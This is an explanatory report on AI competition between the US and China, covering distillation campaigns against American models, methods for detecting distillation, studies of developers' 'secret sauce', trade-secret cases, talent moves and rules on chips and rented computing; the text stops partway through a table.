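OpenAI first complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also spoke out that month. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

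Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still preparing a new model, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but in some of them it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. According to Lawfare, Google also reported an attack, which involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

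The US government made the same accusation in April. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He argued that these let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would share information with companies and help them coordinate their defences, which Lawfare found underwhelming.

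In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July, shortly after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the US government accused the company of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

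By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and reporting far larger numbers. These are its counts from the February post and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
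| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies fairly, and some of the growth could come from better detection. Not every exchange produced a new training example, since Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. In ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

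The broadest accusation came the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US signals-intelligence agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI's name outside China). The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024 and think the Chinese government probably knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

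The accused companies spread their requests over many fake or resold accounts. American developers ban accounts, hide more of their models' reasoning and share intelligence with one another.

### China's replies, and what has happened since September

China's foreign ministry called the April memo's description "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised by 4o4-ai. Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, NDTV reports. Later that month, the state newspaper China Daily carried a warning to Washington over possible sanctions (*US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026).

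According to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. The denial could be true even if Moonshot used some of Claude's answers, because an efficient architecture and training data from another model can both improve the same model.

The two governments also disagree about which uses of a rival's model are wrong. Distillation is legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers, with some exceptions, to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so the clearest offences are breach of contract and any fraud used to get access. Chinese policy encourages distillation to put small, cheap models into factories, but NDTV reports that the government documents do not contain instructions to distil American models. Chinese developers have asked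 their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a new attempt, made in July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users during the busiest two days and linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many attempts succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

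The US government has done less about distillation than its statements might suggest. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had no comprehensive policy on the practice and had not put the accused model developers on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips but does not regulate the use of model outputs.

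### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence about who collected the answers is in the American companies' private records. Anthropic says it identified the companies responsible from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence could show who was responsible, but Anthropic published its conclusions and not the logs. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for chip controls it already supported.

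Some of the dates in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1. One of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but they don't say so. The list therefore can't support the claim that the original R1 owed its success to all 12 models, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough.

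The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when K3 launched, long enough to affect the last stages of training but too short to explain most of a model that size. In its September account, Anthropic says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the passed-on requests to its Opus models. It describes only one attempt on Fable in detail, by Zhipu AI, which abandoned it. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out, but the two public accounts don't match closely. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes an open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b.

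Papers by Chinese researchers are stronger evidence that the practice exists, because the researchers describe using it themselves. Besides the Shanghai project, the Reuters review found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents. These papers concern smaller models or particular skills, so they don't show how much the companies' flagship models depend on American ones.

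Statistical tests could eventually help detect distillation. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, start from the idea that a distilled model should predict its teacher's reasoning unusually well. They train two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers, and check which set the suspect model resembles. The test identified every distilled model with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the study was preliminary, with one teacher of 7 billion weights and suspects of 3 billion. The test also requires the teacher's reasoning, which closed developers hide. Anthropic has Claude's reasoning and can download K3's weights, so it could run such a test and publish the result.

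*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) applies a related method to models already in use. It measures whether a model favours a candidate teacher's outputs more than a reference version of the model does. It reports evidence of possible links involving Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, but warns that the ancestry of modern models is heavily entangled. The web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, so one model can pick up another's habits without anyone intending it. Even a reliable match would not show how much worse the student would have been without its teacher.

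### How much of the catching up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. None of them gave numbers. Anthropic says that in its own experiments it found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but it hasn't published figures either.

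Epoch AI has made the most careful public estimate of how much compute distillation saves, though it describes the evidence as patchy. It first looked at Qwen models trained on R1's answers. To match their scores without those answers, a developer would have needed several times as much pre-training compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Because the saving varies so widely between tests, it probably reflects narrow preparation for mathematics more than general ability.

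Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall. Savings in tokens and weights don't convert directly into savings in compute, but Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold overall.

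That is a large saving, but too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation lets it reach the leader's level with a quarter of what the leader used, it still needs two and a half times as much compute as it has. Leaders also distil their own models, including ones outsiders can't use, so part of the saving is available to both sides.

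Hiding a model's reasoning may protect a leader better than reducing the number of answers that rivals collect, because the amount of data is probably not the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models. If Anthropic had blocked nine tenths of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, 1.3 million would have remained, still more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used. However, DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, and an answer is less useful without the reasoning.

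A follower also can't get all its reasoning ability by imitation. According to Epoch AI, Lambert argues that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings, so the follower needs its own reinforcement learning and the software to run it. The September accusations suggest that a rival's model can make this reinforcement learning cheaper, though the follower still has to pay for the training. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI had Claude write tasks and judge answers, and Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its models practise.

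Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges barely mention those subjects, because better reasoning helps with all kinds of tasks. It adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic again gives no measurements, but if it is right, a leader can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading just by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

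Leading developers can avoid distillation by withholding their best models. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. But a developer that withholds a model gives up revenue from it, and its competitors may keep selling theirs. Zhipu AI reportedly switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model when Fable's safeguards hindered it. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot has begun distilling those two companies' models now that OpenAI and Anthropic are shutting it out.

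The first sign that losing access to American models hurts a follower came in late November, when Zhipu AI missed its planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said new limits on rented chips could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that countermeasures against distillation should hurt interim releases first, since those depend mostly on post-training, while a chip shortage hurts the pre-training of flagships. Yet Zhipu AI released an interim model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while its flagship was delayed. This single delay can't show how much each of the two suspected causes contributed.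 A follower that kept its chips and lost only its access to American models would provide better evidence.

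## Company secrets: how much they are worth and how long they last

A developer can hide its training methods more easily than its model's answers, because customers need to see only the answers. Hidden methods can sustain a lead if they stay hidden until the developer has found better ones, and if they let the developer get much more out of the same compute than a rival can.

### What the same compute buys different developers

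Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what such methods are worth from published test scores. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. If model *i* gets a share *y*ᵢ of the questions right, after a correction for lucky guesses, their equation is

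ln(*y*ᵢ / (1 − *y*ᵢ)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀(*c*ᵢ) + *δ*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢ.

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. On the right, *β*₀ is a constant and *c*ᵢ is the model's training compute. The term *δ*ₜ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that developers share. The term *ν*ⱼ is the same for all models from developer *j* and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term *ε*ᵢ covers everything else, such as tuning for a particular subject.

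The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. An effect *δ* from any of the other terms is equivalent to multiplying compute by *M*, where log₁₀ *M* = *δ*/*β*. With the same compute, models from the last nine months of the data score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year, so shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

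The developer effects convert in the same way. The baseline is the group of small developers, many of them non-profits:

| Developer | Compute advantage over small developers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
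| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | No |

Companies that were not leading the frontier had the largest advantages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were at or near the frontier, but the estimates for them are too uncertain to rule out their having no advantage. The data contain only a few of their models.

Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. All of a company's teams can use its secrets, so a gap this wide suggests that much of a model's efficiency depends on its own purpose and training, or on luck.

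Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share depends on where one starts counting compute, so it is easier to interpret the change between two models. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, which accounts for +2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. The remainder is −1.3, mostly because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for its compute and partly because GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse than the equation predicts.

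Secrets mattered more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first model to pass a low threshold of 15%. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed it with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the saving. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods do more to reduce the compute needed for modest capabilities than to advance the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

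### How far to trust the estimate

The result for the frontier depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The study uses estimates of the model's size and training data from the website lifearchitect.ai. If the true compute were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the rise.

The check that leaves out these estimates has a more serious problem, because it overstates the training compute of its top model, DeepSeek-V3, by about 18 times. It puts that compute at about 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which one gets by multiplying the training tokens by all 671 billion of V3's weights. V3 uses only 37 billion weights on each token, so the real figure is only about four times that of Llama 2 70B. On the study's own slope, four times as much compute adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, while the rise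 from Llama 2's score of 30.2% to V3's 73.2% is about 1.8. Compute therefore explains roughly a quarter of the improvement in this comparison, rather than most of it. A full correction would need new figures for every mixture-of-experts model in the data, and would probably change the slope too.

This error probably makes the study underrate shared methods, and it may be why DeepSeek comes last in the table. It doesn't make secrets look more valuable, because DeepSeek published the design that made V3 so efficient.

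The 7.5-fold estimate of shared progress is also fragile. All of the gain appears between the first and second periods, with none in the third. Among only the major developers, the estimate falls to about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

The term "secret sauce" also overstates how secret these advantages are. It covers whatever makes one developer's models better than another's, including good data, careful engineering and the use of a teacher model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the result on the larger model's outputs. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Neither technique is a secret. A company that has a strong teacher can make a small model with little additional compute, and the regression doesn't count the teacher's compute as part of the small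 model's.

The regression may also err in the other direction, by attributing the effect of some secret knowledge to compute. A developer can use tens of thousands of chips on one training run only if it knows how to keep them working, and the regression includes the result of that skill in compute.

The main result is based on a single test. In a repeat of the analysis using difficult mathematics problems, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, at about 75%. Shared progress rose to 11 times and the spread among models to 186 times, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

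The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. When they are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. The main estimates therefore leave out reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which was probably the most valuable secret any developer held in those years. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show how much such methods have been worth after that.

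### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but it can't do this with an insight, which may exist at once in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the heads of everyone who has worked with it. The report takes the five-level security scale that RAND had already developed for weights and extends it to insights.

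How easily an insight leaks depends on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but the idea behind the transformer could have leaked in an overheard phone call. The most valuable insights are not always complex, so a company can't rely on complexity to protect them.

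Twenty experts in AI and security helped to rate how feasible different attacks would be, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than counts of actual leaks. Some attacks were rated feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. These included attacks through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences. They also saw a newer risk in internal AI assistants, which may search a whole codebase and show employees material they don't have permission to see.

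Stealing an insight can also be worth more than stealing a model's weights, because the insight helps with every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. Anyone who had stolen it before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. But they would have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one, so such a secret is worth far more to a large rival than to a small one, unless the small one can sell it.

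A secret can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. Even if nobody leaks it, it loses its value when another developer finds the same thing or a better method replaces it.

The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower levels of RAND's scale, this is a small burden. At the top two levels, which are meant to stop capable states, companies would have to isolate their researchers in shielded buildings, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and communication. This would slow their research. In Hanson's terms, a company that seals off its teams from one another gives up some of the sharing that made it productive.

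### Staff who change companies

Researchers who change jobs take their insights with them in memory, where no security system can search. Economists call the benefit to the new employer "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from firms that know more. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people in frontier AI as a small, dense network. It traces the ideas behind nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which drew heavily on staff from Google Brain, Google's former AI research team.

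These moves became more frequent in 2025 and 2026. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (2025). Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reports that Andrej Karpathy, Barret Zoph, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper had changed companies by the summer of 2026. In August, Jeff Dean, who had been central to Google's AI strategy, left Google with at least three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research. Google invested in the new company and will supply it with computing, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026), so the two companies may continue to share knowledge with each other.

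*AI Spillover is Different* looks for an effect of such moves in job records from about 16,000 American firms between 2010 and 2023. It finds that firms gain more from AI staff who come from "flat and lean" organisations, probably because people there do a wider range of work and can pass on more of it. Most of the firms studied are ordinary companies that use AI, so the finding may not apply to the few that build frontier models. Job records also don't show what a particular person knew. A company that pays someone $200 million might be paying for a secret, for the person's ability to find the next one, or to keep that person away from a competitor.

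### What trade-secret law protects

California, where many leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so companies there have to rely largely on trade-secret law to keep their knowledge from leaving. American companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, a record and about 20% more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

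In the most closely watched case between AI developers, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information when OpenAI hired them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she noted that xAI had made no allegations about what OpenAI itself had done.

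By June, xAI's case had narrowed to a presentation that an engineer, Xuechen Li, gave to OpenAI during recruitment. xAI said Li had revealed how it trained Grok 4, including its reinforcement learning techniques. Lin found xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets, or that OpenAI had induced him to. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, calling further attempts "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

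According to Mondaq, the court ruled that OpenAI would only have received any secrets Li revealed, and that under federal law a company acquires a trade secret only by actively seeking it. A job candidate who volunteers a former employer's methods may therefore be liable, but a company that merely hears them is not, unless it did something more. An earlier California decision allows employees to use what they know for a new employer.

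xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reports, so the dismissal may not be the last word. OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs on the same day. The judge refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, had not been "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

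Apple made a stronger claim in a suit over hardware that it filed against OpenAI in July. It alleges that a former engineer used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files after leaving, and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring actual parts. No court has yet tested these allegations. But the contrast with xAI's suit suggests that the law protects files and objects fairly well and gives much less protection to ideas that someone can remember and explain in an interview, which include many of the most valuable insights in AI.

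### Publishing less

Companies have more control over what they publish. OpenAI was already saying almost nothing about its methods by the time it released GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. This was a marked change for Google, whose researchers had published the transformer.

Sometimes rivals already know what a company publishes. In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, so publishing them mainly informed everyone else.

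A developer that publishes nothing also gives up the recognition its researchers want and the free testing and improvement that a published method gets from other people. Developers behind the frontier have less to protect, which may partly explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their models in such detail. Their disclosures have kept public knowledge advancing while American companies have said less.

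### What insiders know

Buck and Anders, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, try to quantify the advantage of working inside a frontier company. Buck compares taking such a job with owning a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know about AI *n* months from now. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if *n* were 2.5, and company staff whom Buck asked tended to give similar answers.

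The estimate is for a researcher who is looking for information that helps make AI safe and who already talks to people at the companies all the time. A less connected outsider would gain more, and so would a competitor, which would look for different things. Buck thinks insiders learn most about how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do, and considers algorithms and architectures the least important part. The 2.5-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a rival would need to match a secret training method.

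According to the post, OpenAI had an early version of the o1 method by November 2023 and released the first o1 model ten months later. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months after that. The method therefore went from an internal project to a published recipe in about 14 months, most of them before OpenAI announced it. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach. If so, the secret lasted partly because nobody outside was looking for it.

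Buck thinks such long silences have become rarer because competition forces companies to release their models soon after training them. That could change if one company got so far ahead that it faced less pressure to release its models and could keep the best ones for its own research. Outsiders would then learn less, at a time when each month of delay mattered more.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2024

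Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected secrets to become far more valuable. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, he argued that stealing American algorithmic secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He wrote that better algorithms were improving compute efficiency about threefold a year, and that American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their discoveries secret.

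His tenfold figure depends on how long secrets last. Suppose one developer makes all the progress in algorithms, efficiency grows by a factor of 10⁰·⁵ (about 3.2) each year, and every discovery stays secret for *L* years. The developer's compute is then 10^(0.5 × *L*) times as effective as anyone else's. Secrets would have to last two years to be worth as much as a tenfold larger cluster. If they last six months, the length of Google DeepMind's reported embargo, the advantage is about 1.8 times. Rivals also make discoveries, so the real advantage would be smaller.

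Aschenbrenner's second argument doesn't rely on this steady rate. He thought that developers were running out of text to train on and that simply adding compute would soon stop working. Whoever found a way past this "data wall", perhaps through reinforcement learning or AI-generated data, would have an advantage that rivals couldn't match with any number of chips. He wrote that the important ideas had been public until about 2022, which was why so many companies had decent models. Now that the leading companies had stopped publishing, he expected a few American ones to pull far ahead.

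He also thought they would fail to keep their secrets. He described thousands of people with access to them, almost no background checks and researchers who talked freely at parties. According to an indictment he quotes, one Google engineer got confidential files past the company's security by pasting them into a notes application and saving them as PDFs. He predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. He thought companies could protect these breakthroughs, because only dozens of people need the details of any one of them. He pointed out that trading firms keep their secrets, even though an hour's conversation could give away their whole advantage.

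He was right about where the next advance would come from. Within months of his essay, OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But o1 didn't keep OpenAI far ahead, and the best open-weight models have since mostly stayed within months of the public frontier.

This doesn't refute him, because he predicted a wide gap only if the secrets didn't leak. A narrow gap could mean that they leaked, or that they were never worth as much as he thought. The public record suggests that followers did at least part of their catching up through independent work. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, before OpenAI announced o1, and it has explained how it made V3 so efficient. Distillation also helped followers by giving them some of the benefit of a secret method without revealing it. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows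 how much ordinary espionage contributed.

The value of compute is also less settled than either Aschenbrenner or the MIT study suggests. Google has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure and staff, yet in August 2026 its flagship model was months late and critics said it was behind in AI coding, The Straits Times reports. Compute alone evidently didn't keep Google ahead. Outsiders can't tell whether it lacked its rivals' secrets, good management or luck.

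Aschenbrenner recognised that secrecy slows research. A security programme that slows it by 10% may be worthwhile for a country but not for a company whose competitors don't adopt one. For its lead to compound, a company has to find new methods faster than its old ones leak, but the precautions against leaks also slow its research. That trade-off would become easier if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would need to know the results.

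## Chips and rented computing: the part of the technology that has to be bought

An engineer who changes jobs can bring a training method from memory, but the new employer needs chips to use it. Almost no AI developer can make its own chips, so the companies that sell or rent them, and the governments that regulate those companies, have some control over how far a developer gets with what it has copied.

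### From a design to a working chip

A stolen chip design is of little use without a factory that can etch billions of tiny switches onto a piece of silicon without too many defects. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. AI chips also need very fast memory next to the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A rival with a copied design would have to persuade these suppliers to sell to it, or spend years learning to replace them.

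The Chinese start-up Biren designed its own AI chip, which it released in August 2022 and said could run three times as fast as comparable products. TSMC suspended its services to Biren that year to comply with US rules, according to SCMP's *Latest US sanctions strike strong blow to China’s GPU champions*. TSMC had already stopped taking orders from Huawei's chip-design unit after the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019.

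The US government tightened this control in November 2026 by narrowing a procedure that had let factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have since begun pausing shipments to companies such as ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

### Competitors as suppliers

Companies that compete over AI models still sell each other the computing power to build them. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them for its Gemini models. It also rents them to Anthropic, which announced in October 2025 that it would get access to up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

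Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains as both supplier and shareholder when Claude sells. In 2008, Hanson listed this kind of interdependence among the things that narrow a winner's margin. This arrangement also means that a developer with enough money and a willing supplier can reach the frontier without designing a chip. Google could still decide to keep more TPUs for itself, but Anthropic is less exposed to that because it also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia.

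### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Secrets about AI hardware are most valuable to someone who can get the hardware too. Linwei Ding, the Google software engineer in the indictment that Aschenbrenner quoted, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's TPUs, a custom networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, said the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of ten thousand chips.

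A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

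On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The coordinating software was probably the most useful thing Ding took, because any large cluster needs much of what it does. The TPU secrets would have been much harder to use without a factory willing to make the chips. To copy Google's platform, Zhisuan would have had to get ten thousand chips from a supplier. The penalty Chhabria imposed was modest for secrets of this kind, but above the standard range of zero to six months.

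### The American rule on rented chips

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A year later it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates, and many began renting computing instead, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that they did not cover computing sold as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

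A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing power, which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek valued chip time at $2 an hour, so its published cost of $5.6 million for V3 represents 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 760 similar chips. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many active weights as V3, so training it on the same amount of text would take over a year on those chips. A Chinese developer can therefore do useful experiments below the threshold, but would struggle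 to train a new flagship model.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some obvious ways around it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large job among linked sites. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator switches them from permitted customers to Chinese ones. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

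This is where the main routes to rented computing stand:

| Route for a Chinese company | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| Large clusters outside the US | The data centre's supplier or operator needs a licence, which BIS decides case by case |
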